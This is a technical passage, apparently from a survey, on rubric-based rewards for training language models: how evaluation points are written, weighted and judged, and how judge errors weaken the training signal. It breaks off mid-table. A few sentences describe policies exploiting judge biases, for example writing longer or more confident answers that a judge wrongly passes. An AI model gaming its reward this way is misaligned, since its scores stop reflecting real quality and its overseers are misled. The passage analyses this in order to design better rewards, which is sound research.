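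Having a reference answer mattered more than which model wrote the evaluation points. Without a reference, lists from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. With o3-mini's lists, adding a reference raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%. Using only the essential points lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the pitfalls did not change it. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because a model can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

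### Documents

Some subjects have no reference answers, but documents are more plentiful, and a model can draw both the questions and the points from them. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. A model first described each document's main contribution, concepts and style of reasoning. It then used the description and the document to write questions that make sense without the source, each with a passage and a weighted list of 5 to 10 points. Finally, it added expected terms and checking hints to each point.

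A program then checked only the structure of the examples, discarding those with too few points, missing fields, negative weights or an empty question. Nothing tested whether a point was true to the document or whether answers would differ on it. The points aren't atomic either, since each can have several required elements and the judge can award any amount up to its full weight.

During training, the policy received only the question, while the judge also received the passage. This lets a fairly cheap judge check specialised facts that it may not have learned. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents. These results come from a single run, the same judge model scored both the training and test answers, and nobody compared its verdicts with people's.

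The outside tests give stronger evidence. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA's main set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on its Diamond set. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model scored about chance before training, and some of the gain could come from handling the format better. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.9 and 2.8 points.

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) filtered its source material much more heavily. It used survey articles, in which specialists have already decided which findings in a field matter. A search returned 615,000 candidate articles, of which 134,000 were available in full and 54,000 were literature surveys. GPT-4.1 mini turned suitable sections into questions with reference answers. It then rated whether each question made sense on its own and how much experts' answers would vary, and the researchers dropped questions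 that scored badly on either. About 21,000 questions in 75 fields remained, with 160,000 evaluation points.

For each question, the model wrote two lists of points, one from the question and the reference answer and one from the question alone. Each list had four points about specific information, two about depth of explanation and two about citing particular papers. The model merged the lists, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by importance. An automatic search then removed points about papers it couldn't find on Google Scholar, and the top eight remaining points were kept. About 61% of the final points came from the reference-based list.

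Thirty-one researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, checked a sample. They thought that 87% of the points in the merged lists deserved at least a sentence in an answer. Lists written from the question alone had the highest share of vacuous, wrong or unclear points, at 11%. Some of these points required the answer to cite papers that don't exist, and others only restated the question. The three kinds of list were otherwise close. For 69% to 74% of the points, depending on the list, the researchers expected an answer to be worse if it left the point out.

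The lists helped a judge only modestly. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts' choice between two answers 71% of the time on its own and 74% with the merged lists, while experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. Document-based points also tend to reward longer answers. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word limit, one research system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its score rose from 76% to 85%. The paper uses its lists only for evaluation and doesn't train a policy on them.

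### People's reasons for a preference

Datasets of human preferences often include written explanations of why one answer was better than another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, extracted "atomic rationales" from such explanations for MetaJudge, a method for checking whether a judge prefers an answer for the same reasons people do. For 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, they gave GPT-5 the conversation, both answers and the annotators' comments.

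Each point GPT-5 wrote had to name a specific problem that the comments supported, with numbers or examples where possible. The model had to drop general praise, vague complaints and statements that contradicted each other, and it could not add its own judgements. It merged duplicates, keeping the more specific version, and listed everything it had ignored, with a reason. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, because shorter or longer lists usually came from poor feedback. They found the points faithful to the originals in 93 cases that they read.

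In one pair of answers, both advertise a product called Tips, and the advertisements were supposed to stay within 100 characters and mention playing in advance. The annotators' reasons became four points: the first answer leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and the second leaves out playing in advance. These points describe two particular texts, so someone would have to rewrite them as "names the product Tips", "keeps each advertisement within 100 characters" and so on to score new answers. *RLBFF* (2025) does part of this by converting HelpSteer3's feedback into yes-or-no principles, each backed by a passage from that feedback, and training reward models on them.

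Points drawn from annotators' stated reasons come from differences that people noticed, so they separate at least the two answers the annotators saw. They also capture reasons a model may miss. When Wang and colleagues had 19 strong models give five reasons for each preference, even the best matched only about 40% of the human reasons. However, these points leave out strengths that both answers share and faults that both avoid. They are also expensive to collect, and some of the annotated examples may be discarded. For a separate creative-writing set, the researchers kept only the 207 of 350 examples on which three annotators agreed.

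Wang and colleagues used the points to train judges rather than to score a policy's answers directly. A judge earned reward only if it picked the right answer and its reasons matched the reasons people gave. A policy trained with that judge scored 69.1% on creative-writing prompts, compared with 62.0% when the judge was trained only on the choices.

### One list for everything, or one for each prompt

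Gunjal and colleagues' fixed list required every answer to be correct, complete, concise and helpful, and it did worse than lists written for each question. The researchers say this is because the fixed list didn't cover what a particular question requires or how answers to it typically go wrong.

General lists have one practical advantage, which is that a person can check them. Someone can read and properly test four points, or forty, but nobody will read 20,000 machine-written lists closely enough to find the faulty points. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes reusable libraries of criteria as an alternative to writing a new list every time.

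Many systems combine general criteria with points specific to the task. HealthBench uses consensus criteria alongside points for the individual conversation. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) extracts points for each research goal from a scientific paper and applies the same general guidelines to every research plan. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which scores agents that operate software on a screen, has a standard list of points for each category of task. To keep out invented requirements, it lets a model add up to two points for the specific task, each tied to an explicit phrase or value in the instruction.

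Answers to the same prompt are better scored with one shared list of criteria than with a separate list for each. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Max score answers using either shared criteria, which it wrote from the prompt alone, or criteria it wrote afresh for each answer. Shared criteria were more accurate by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two answers per prompt, by 1.0 on one with four and by 1.5 on one with six. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the trend makes sense. GRPO compares the answers in a group, and if each answer has its own list, a higher reward may only mean that its list was easier.

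### Points that every answer already meets

A model that sees the question and a correct source, but no attempts, will write down the main facts, which any competent answer contains. For example, one ResearchQA question asks for strategies to shorten the training time of BERT, an early language model. One of its points requires the answer to include strategies that increase computational efficiency, which almost any answer would do. A sample answer got full marks on that point but nothing on another about citing the paper that introduced a particular training algorithm. Such citation points can also fail to separate a policy's answers, because a policy without access to a search engine may miss them in every attempt.

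*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* addresses the problem with an "anti-saturation" rule in its generating instructions: most criteria should not soon become "yes" for every candidate. The rule is sensible, but a model that hasn't seen the candidates has to guess which criteria they will all soon meet.

The ice question shows how a careful extraction can still run into this. Suppose the reference answer is: "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, so it expands by about 9%. About nine tenths of an iceberg therefore lies under water." It contains a reason for floating, a reason for the expansion, a percentage and a consequence. The question asks why ice floats, so the percentage can go. Expansion doesn't need its own point, because it nearly repeats the difference in density.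 With weights on Gunjal and colleagues' scale, that leaves:

1. Gives ice's lower density than liquid water as the reason why it floats. (Essential, 5)
2. Gives the open lattice of molecules in ice as the reason why ice is less dense. (Important, 4)
3. States that about nine tenths of floating ice lies below the surface. (Optional, 1)

All four original answers, A to D, meet point 1, provided they connect density with floating. A, B and C meet point 2, and only A meets point 3, which is optional. Without point 3, A, B and C tie at 1.0 and D gets 5/9. The advantages are then +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, the same as in the earlier case where only D fell short. Restoring point 3 breaks the tie in favour of A, but it does so by rewarding the one fact in the list that doesn't help to explain why ice floats.

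Point 1 doesn't separate any of the answers in this group, but it may still be worth keeping. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) derives points from the instruction alone and deliberately keeps requirements that every acceptable answer meets, even if they distinguish no pair of answers. Such a point begins to separate answers as soon as one fails it. A policy that had learned to write at length about lattices might later stop mentioning density, and without point 1 it would lose no reward for the omission.

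## Finding points that separate good answers from bad

With a set of sample answers, the writer can count how many miss each point instead of guessing from the question and a reference answer alone.

### Pass rates

A point's pass rate, p, is the probability that a given model's answer to the prompt meets the point. A point with weight w adds w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the weighted sum, before division by the total weight. If the model writes eight answers independently, all eight get the same verdict with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

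| Pass rate | Variance at weight 1 | Chance that two answers differ | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.19 | 37.5% | 10% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 18% | 43% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.01 | 2% | 92% |

Because the formula squares the weight, a heavy point can matter even if it rarely divides a group. An essential point of weight 5 that one answer in twenty misses adds 1.19, nearly five times as much as a point of weight 1 that half the answers miss.

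When the same answers tend to meet two points, the covariance of those points also adds to the variance of the total score. In the three-point ice list, with weights 5, 4 and 1 and answers A to D, the density point adds nothing, the lattice point adds 3, and the nine-tenths point adds 0.19. The covariance of the last two adds another 0.5, because the only answer that mentions nine tenths also explains the lattice.

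In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the model that writes their points a rule of thumb: answers should fail about half of the list. This resembles the p = 0.5 row of the table but is a looser requirement. If every answer meets the same five of ten points and fails the other five, the list satisfies the rule but doesn't separate the answers.

Better answers meet a useful point more often than worse ones do, so high variance isn't enough either. A point that requires the density of ice to three decimal places might divide a group evenly, yet it has no bearing on whether the answer explains why ice floats. A point's edge, μ, is its average score over pairs of a better and a worse answer, where a pair scores +1 if only the better answer meets the point, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both get the same verdict. If better answers meet a point 70% of the time and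 worse ones 30%, the edge is 0.4. If both meet it half the time, the variance is at its maximum but the edge is zero.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, February 2026) introduces Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method built around both properties. RRD starts from eight sample answers to a prompt, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, GPT-4o reads the prompt and the samples and writes a first list of points. If more than two of the eight answers meet a point, RRD treats it as too broad, and GPT-4o writes exactly two narrower points. GPT-4o is shown the other points so that it doesn't repeat them.

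New points go through two filters. The first discards any point that favours answers by Llama 3 8B, a small model, over answers by GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model usually writes the better answer. The second discards a point if a model judges that existing points cover or contradict it. The model is told to treat a point as covered if existing points convey 70% of its meaning. The cycle of splitting and filtering stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the lists grew from an average of 7.4 points to about 20 by the third round.

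The quality filter can fail when people prefer a cautious answer, a short one or a refusal, because the stronger model may not be the one that gives it. Shen and colleagues recommend turning the filter off in such cases or comparing several strong models.

The splitting rule is also meant to produce rarer points than the variance formula would choose. A point that four of the eight samples meet has the highest possible variance, but RRD still splits it to get points that at most a quarter of the samples meet. A small policy will probably meet those points less often than GPT-4o and Gemini do. A point with a 5% pass rate fails to separate the samples in two thirds of groups, but with twenty such points, at least one will almost always separate them.

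### The error bound

Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on the probability that the weighted list prefers the worse of two answers:

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the vector of weights and μ is the vector of edges. Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which shows how much each point's votes vary around their average and how much different points' errors vary together. On average, the weighted votes favour the better answer by w·μ, so the list picks the worse answer only if the noise outweighs that margin. The proof assumes that every edge is positive and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution.

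If m points have equal weights, the same edge μ and noise variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between every two of them, the exponent becomes −mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]). With twenty points that are each right three times in four, μ is 0.5. If σ² is 1 and their errors are independent, the bound is 8%. If the correlation is 0.2, the bound is 59%, and adding more such points can never bring it below 54%. A bound of 59% is useless as a forecast, because guessing is wrong only half the time, but the formula shows that adding points helps much less when they fail on the same answers.

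### Whitened weights

The best weights depend on the edges, which can't be estimated without labels for which answer is better. The covariance Σ can be estimated from verdicts on ordinary answers alone, so RRD sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. This method, called whitening, transforms the verdicts so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, then weights them equally.

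Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it. Suppose three points have the same variance, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is unrelated to both. Whitening gives them weights of about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. For two exact duplicates, the weights would approach 0.71 each, so the pair would still count 1.4 times as much as a single point.

It also has a side effect. For uncorrelated points, the weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so a point that 95% of answers meet gets 2.3 times the weight of a point that half of them meet. A judge's mistake on the nearly uniform point then costs more too. (Item response theory, which comes up again under combining verdicts, is another way to derive weights from verdicts.)

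### Results with older judges

Shen and colleagues tested the lists on two sets of answer pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. PPE has about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Points | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
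|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| With sample answers shown | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Points written from the prompt alone made the judge worse in every column. On JudgeBench they did worse than guessing, which may be partly due to ties if the scoring counts them as errors. Showing sample answers gave GPT-4o its largest gain on JudgeBench, 23.9 points, but in the other three columns a list written in one pass with samples did slightly worse than no list. Only RRD did better than no list in all four columns. With 350 pairs, a difference of a few points on JudgeBench could be chance, but the three weighting methods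 ranked in the same order in all four columns.

The choice of model for the samples mattered more than the weights. With whitened weights and GPT-4o writing the points, samples from GPT-4o and Gemini together led to 73.3% on JudgeBench, and samples from Gemini alone led to 72.4%. Samples from GPT-4o alone led to 62.3%, and a mixture of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B led to 60.3%. The paper credits the variety of reasoning styles, but Gemini alone did nearly as well as GPT-4o and Gemini together, which suggests that the strength of the samples matters more.

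Some of the gain may also come from the list passing Gemini's knowledge to GPT-4o. One JudgeBench question asks whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible in a lawsuit. The first list has a point about avoiding overgeneralisation. The final list states the legal exception for cases where character is directly at issue, which strongly hints at one of the options, although RRD's instructions forbid points that answer the question.

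Both judges date from 2024. A current model may well choose the better answer more often without a list, which would leave less room for a list to improve its choices.

### Training a policy on the finer points

Shen and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 real user prompts. GPT-4o wrote the lists, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, gave the verdicts. The Qwen policy's reward rose by 150–160% with RRD and by 10–20% with simpler lists.

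These percentages are not comparable, because each method's gain was measured on its own list. If one policy rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on a strict list and another rises from 0.75 to 0.85 on a lenient list, the gains are 150% and 13%, although the answers might have improved equally.

The difference is smaller on common tests. On BiGGen Bench, a set of varied open-ended tasks, Qwen scored 77.9 before training, 79.2 after training on a one-pass list with samples, and 82.8 after training on RRD with whitened weights. Llama's scores were 67.0, 66.9 and 71.1. On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen's accuracy rose by 5.5 points and its completeness by 12.5.

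Splitting can also reward the wrong things, as one example from the published lists shows. A user asked for a sales email, as short as possible, about a service that speeds up online shops. The first list had seven points, including a limit of 100 words. The final list has thirty, and an email that met them all would be long. It rewards an analogy, a case study, a metaphor, technical details such as caching, and a sense of urgency, and two of its points reward nearly the same claim about search rankings. A single vague point about concise language replaces the word limit.

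Another prompt says that there are ten apples today and one was eaten yesterday, and asks how many are left. RRD added two points that reward imaginative storytelling about the apples. The method relies on different answers differing in some respect, but on an easy question the remaining differences may not matter.

### Separating two strong answers

*Chasing the Tail* concentrates on the best answers and gives a mathematical reason for doing so. When a policy is trained to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If true quality and reward are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trained policy's expected quality is an average over reward levels, with level u weighted in proportion to exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, the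 top tenth of the reward scale carries 63% of the weight. A reward that orders only the best tenth of answers correctly can therefore come close to the ideal result, while a reward that reverses their order fails badly as β shrinks.

A weak policy rarely writes excellent answers, so the method takes them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a first list of criteria from the prompt. In each round, the method scores a pool of answers with the current list, and GPT-4.1 revises the list to capture what distinguishes the top two. In one medical example, two strong answers had tied. The revised list required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

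The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health prompts with lists from different pools. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family, and GPT-4.1 chose the winners. The last two columns show how often, in a separate test, the list ranked pairs of answers from each of these models the same way as GPT-4.1, counting ties as errors.

| How the list was refined | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger model's answers | Agreement, weaker model's answers |
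|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better samples helped, and agreement improved most on the stronger model's answers. Even on those answers, scoring with the best list still tied or misordered more than half of the pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the lists and chose the winners, so the win rates may overstate the gain, but scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' points, changed in much the same way. Longer training runs also held up better with the refined lists, while scores with the prompt-only lists peaked early and then fell.

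The method did less well in tests by Shen and colleagues. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench it reached 67.6%, barely above the 66.8% for a one-pass list with samples, and on BiGGen Bench it raised Qwen's score by only 0.7 points. But Shen and colleagues used other models and tasks, and they had developed a competing method.

### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Human choices between answers can show directly whether a point has a positive edge. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs in which one answer is already marked as preferred. A large model describes each answer on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and must quote the passages in the instruction and the answer that support each remark. It then turns the differences between the two descriptions into a short list of points. *CDRRM* keeps the list only if a judge using it chooses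 the preferred answer.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples to write such lists. With these lists, an untrained judge of the same size averaged 85.8% over three preference benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model that also judges by criteria. Training the judge as well raised the average to 87.0%.

They also argue for short lists. In an existing dataset, most examples had at least seven points, yet deleting a few at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. The error bound reconciles this with RRD, which lets lists grow to twenty, because a new point helps if it adds independent information but does little if it repeats an old one.

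CDRRM's writer sees both answers in a pair, so each pair gets its own list of criteria. This is a drawback for reinforcement learning, where comparing a group of answers fairly requires one list for all of them.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the writer only the prompt. Its method, Rubric-ARM, trains the writer by reinforcement learning. The writer earns a reward of 1 if a judge using its list picks the answer people preferred, and 0 otherwise. The judge has the same goal, and the two take turns training, starting with the judge. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because an untrained judge gives the writer a noisier signal.

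Both models have 8 billion parameters. The same base model scored 58.9% on the same benchmarks when prompted to write lists and judge without any training, and 70.1% after training only to imitate example lists and judgments.

One test prompt asks whether a thumb war is violent. The rejected answer discusses armed conflict, yet JudgeLRM, which judges without a list of evaluation points, chose it. Rubric-ARM's list has six points, including a respectful tone and a balanced analysis. The decisive point requires the answer to say whether a thumb war in particular is violent, which the rejected answer never does.

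As a reward for GRPO, Rubric-ARM raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on instruction-following and chat benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for RM-R1. Its judge compares each new answer with one reference answer in both orders, so the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and at least a quarter of the pairs in a group of eight answers must tie. The judge does not give a separate verdict on each point.

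*Checklists Are Better than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks for points in the ways answers to a prompt can fail. Xu and colleagues compared policies trained on pairs of better and worse answers, including pairs chosen with these checklists. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the untrained policy scored 77.3. Choosing the pairs with a model judge alone lowered the score to 75.2, while the checklists raised it to 78.6 and Rubric-ARM raised it to 80.4. On InfoBench, which tests more open-ended instructions, Rubric-ARM scored 83.7. The checklists scored 84.1 in the published results and 81.5 when Xu and colleagues reran the test.

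### From general to specific

More specific points usually separate answers better. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written points at different levels of detail, and points written for the particular question identified the better answer most accurately.

*RubricHub* automates turning coarse criteria into finer ones. It contains roughly 110,000 prompts with criteria lists, covering medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. The paper shows that scores from these lists clearly separate models of different sizes, and treats this as evidence that the lists distinguish good answers from bad. For training, a low tie rate among one policy's answers to the same prompt would be stronger evidence.

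### Expert writing as the better answer

The methods so far treat a stronger model's answers or people's choices as the standard. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used published expert writing instead. They removed one section from a computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared the two versions side by side and preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With a machine-written list of points, the model's version scored higher every time.

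If the published section really is better, that list ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order. It listed the claims, methods and results that the section should convey. A replacement that summarised the whole paper met many of these points, while the original authors had deliberately left much of that material for other sections.

Li and colleagues corrected this by changing the instructions for writing lists. They gave a second model the current instructions, the average gap between the scores of the expert's and the model's text, and the cases where the model's text had won. The second model revised the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. The first trial used only 52 sections, from eight training papers and five validation papers. On the validation papers, the gap moved from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds. The new lists gave credit for leaving things out and keeping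 to the purpose of the section.

The lists seem to measure something about quality, not just whether a human wrote the paper. To check this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. The gap was 1.39 for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on such lists, and wrote a new set after each round to catch the remaining faults. The results also show that a gain on one list may not carry over to another. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the first round of training raised the score on the first set of lists from 8.1 to 11.0, but lowered it on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. After training on both, the lowest score on any of three sets was 9.6, compared with 8.1 for the untrained model.

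In blind tests, the authors preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on continuations of stories. These margins are large, but there were only 38 comparisons, the judges had developed the method, and they weren't comparing the model with expert writers. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the list score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

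The story lists also missed a change in style. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human stories, 13 in the model's before training and 27 after. Adding a reward that a program computed from features such as sentence and paragraph length lowered the average to 20 words, and the list score stayed at 8.2.

Even with well-aligned lists, scores depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B, judging stories and Wikipedia articles with the improved lists, still scored the model's text above the human's, while all the stronger judges Li and colleagues tried favoured the human's.

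## Choosing the judge and how it is asked

Even a point that separates good answers from bad ones loses some of its value when the judge makes mistakes. How much it loses depends on the judge model and on whether the prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer or a rating, asks for an explanation before or after the decision, and shows the judge one point or the whole list.

### How judge error shrinks a difference

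A judge can pass an answer that doesn't meet a point (a false pass) or fail an answer that does (a false fail). Let α be the share of failing answers that the judge passes, and β the share of passing answers that it fails. If a share p of the answers truly meets the point, the judge passes this share:

α(1 − p) + (1 − β)p = α + (1 − α − β)p

The leading α is the same for better and worse answers, so it cancels when we subtract their pass rates. The difference, which is the point's edge, therefore shrinks to 1 − α − β times its original size.

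Suppose 75% of the better answers and 25% of the worse ones say that ice is less dense than water because of its open lattice.

| α | β | Better answers passed | Worse answers passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 73.75% | 31.25% | 0.425 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 81.25% | 53.75% | 0.275 |

The middle case would need about 1.5 times as many answers, and the last about 3.5 times as many, to detect the difference as reliably as with a perfect judge. If α + β = 1, the factor is zero and the verdicts contain no information. If the sum is greater than 1, the judge favours the worse answers.

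*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, gives the same factor for the strength of the training signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows as the factor falls, stops at zero and reverses below it. Its experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors added to the rewards found the boundary between learning and reversal at zero.

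Above zero, training can tolerate a lot of random error. In coding runs reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best test score was 0.892 with 5% of each kind of error, 0.851 with 40% of each and 0.781 with 50%. The first two scores come from single runs and the third is the average of two. Taking the best score from each run probably overstates how well the noisy runs did.

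The factor understates how much judge errors weaken the training signal from rare points. Gupta and Joshi note that it is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in ten meets a point and that point alone decides the reward. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, the judge correctly passes 9.5% of all answers and wrongly passes another 9%, so almost half of the rewarded answers don't meet the point. In a large group, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers falls to 66% of what it would be with a perfect judge. For a point that half the answers meet, it falls only to 85%. Recursive Rubric Decomposition deliberately produces rare points, so it needs a judge with few false passes.

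All this assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer meets the point. If the judge wrongly passes confident or long answers more often, α varies between answers, and the policy can learn to write the kind the judge wrongly passes.

Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. On a set of mathematics problems, one language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey wrongly passed 33.6% of bad answers and wrongly failed 16.2% of good ones, a factor of 0.50. A reward model, tested on other data, wrongly passed only 2.0% but wrongly failed 39.2%, a factor of 0.59. It isn't settled which kind of error is worse. In coding experiments that the survey describes, with the factor held at 0.3, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 without errors. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* swapped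 the two error rates and found that neither kind was generally worse.

### Sixteen comparisons of how to ask

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changes to the judge's prompt affect the trained policy. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Medical training used about 17,000 prompts from RaR-Medicine, and science training used about 16,400 from RaR-Science, both with machine-written lists.

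The medical policies then answered questions from HealthBench and 500 held-out RaR-Medicine prompts. The science policies answered questions from ResearchQA and 500 held-out RaR-Science prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that was not used in training, graded the answers. Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 comparisons for each change to the prompt. These comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy is used in two tests.

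In the reference setting, the judge saw one evaluation point per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. Each experiment changed one of these features. The table below summarises the results, using the published means and standard deviations. A gain or loss counts as clear if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means don't overlap, which is a lenient test. Average changes are on a 100-point scale.

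| Change to the reference setting | Higher score, of 16 | Clear gains | Clear losses | Average change, 3B judge | Average change, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Verdict before critique | 12 | 5 | 1 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| All points in one call | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

In 31 of the 48 comparisons, the difference is within the run-to-run spread. The counts are also weaker evidence than they look, since 16 tosses of a fair coin give at least ten heads 23% of the time. These policies are small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter policy, using the same model as the judge, but they reported only the best checkpoint for each test and did not report the spread.

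### Yes or no, or a rating

Ratings worked better with the stronger judge. They led to a higher score in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three with the 3B judge. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, they did better in three of four tests.

The likely reason is that ratings break ties. They lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the share of uniform groups in seven. They did not consistently make the judge more accurate. With three stronger models as the reference, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings in all four of its combinations, while the 3B judge was more accurate in three of four.

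Ratings also looked more repeatable than yes/no verdicts in seven of eight combinations, but the measure favours ratings because it counts a change from 7 to 8 as a tenth of a disagreement and a change from yes to no as a whole one. For GRPO, though, even a one-point change can reverse the order of two close answers.

Ratings make most sense for points that an answer can partly meet. A score of 6 out of 10 has no clear meaning for "States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa". The machine-written points in these experiments often contain several requirements, so some of the benefit of ratings may come from partial credit, which splitting the points would also have provided. Zhang and colleagues did not test ratings on strictly atomic points.

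### Verdict first, or critique first

Sixteen comparisons tested three formats: verdict before critique, critique before verdict, and verdict alone. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best score in 12 of them, including two ties for first place.

All the clear gains over the reference setting came with the 3B judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average gain was close to zero, and the only clear difference favoured writing the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes a wrong critique and then follows it. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, verdict-first scored higher on three of four tests, by less than a point each, and 3.5 points lower on the fourth.

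Verdict-first prompts scored higher than verdict-only prompts in 12 comparisons and lower in three, even though a model writes its output in order and a critique that follows the verdict can't change it. The instruction to justify the verdict may make the judge more careful, or the difference may be partly chance.

Tie rates alone can mislead, as one verdict-only run shows. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge on medical prompts, 69.4% of answer pairs tied over the first 80 steps, compared with 34.8% in the reference setting. Uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. Yet final scores were slightly higher without the critique, at 26.2 against 26.1 on HealthBench and 32.3 against 32.1 on RaR-Medicine.

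Stronger judges seem to benefit from reasoning before they decide. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges decide correctly whether an answer meets a point, using 3,486 cases that each contain an instruction, an answer and one point. On a sample of these cases, it compares four ways of asking Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met points that the judge passes and the share of unmet points that it fails. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the shrinkage factor.

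| How the judge was asked | Qwen2.5-32B accuracy | Factor | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point, reasons first | 77.4% | 0.55 | 82.2% | 0.64 |
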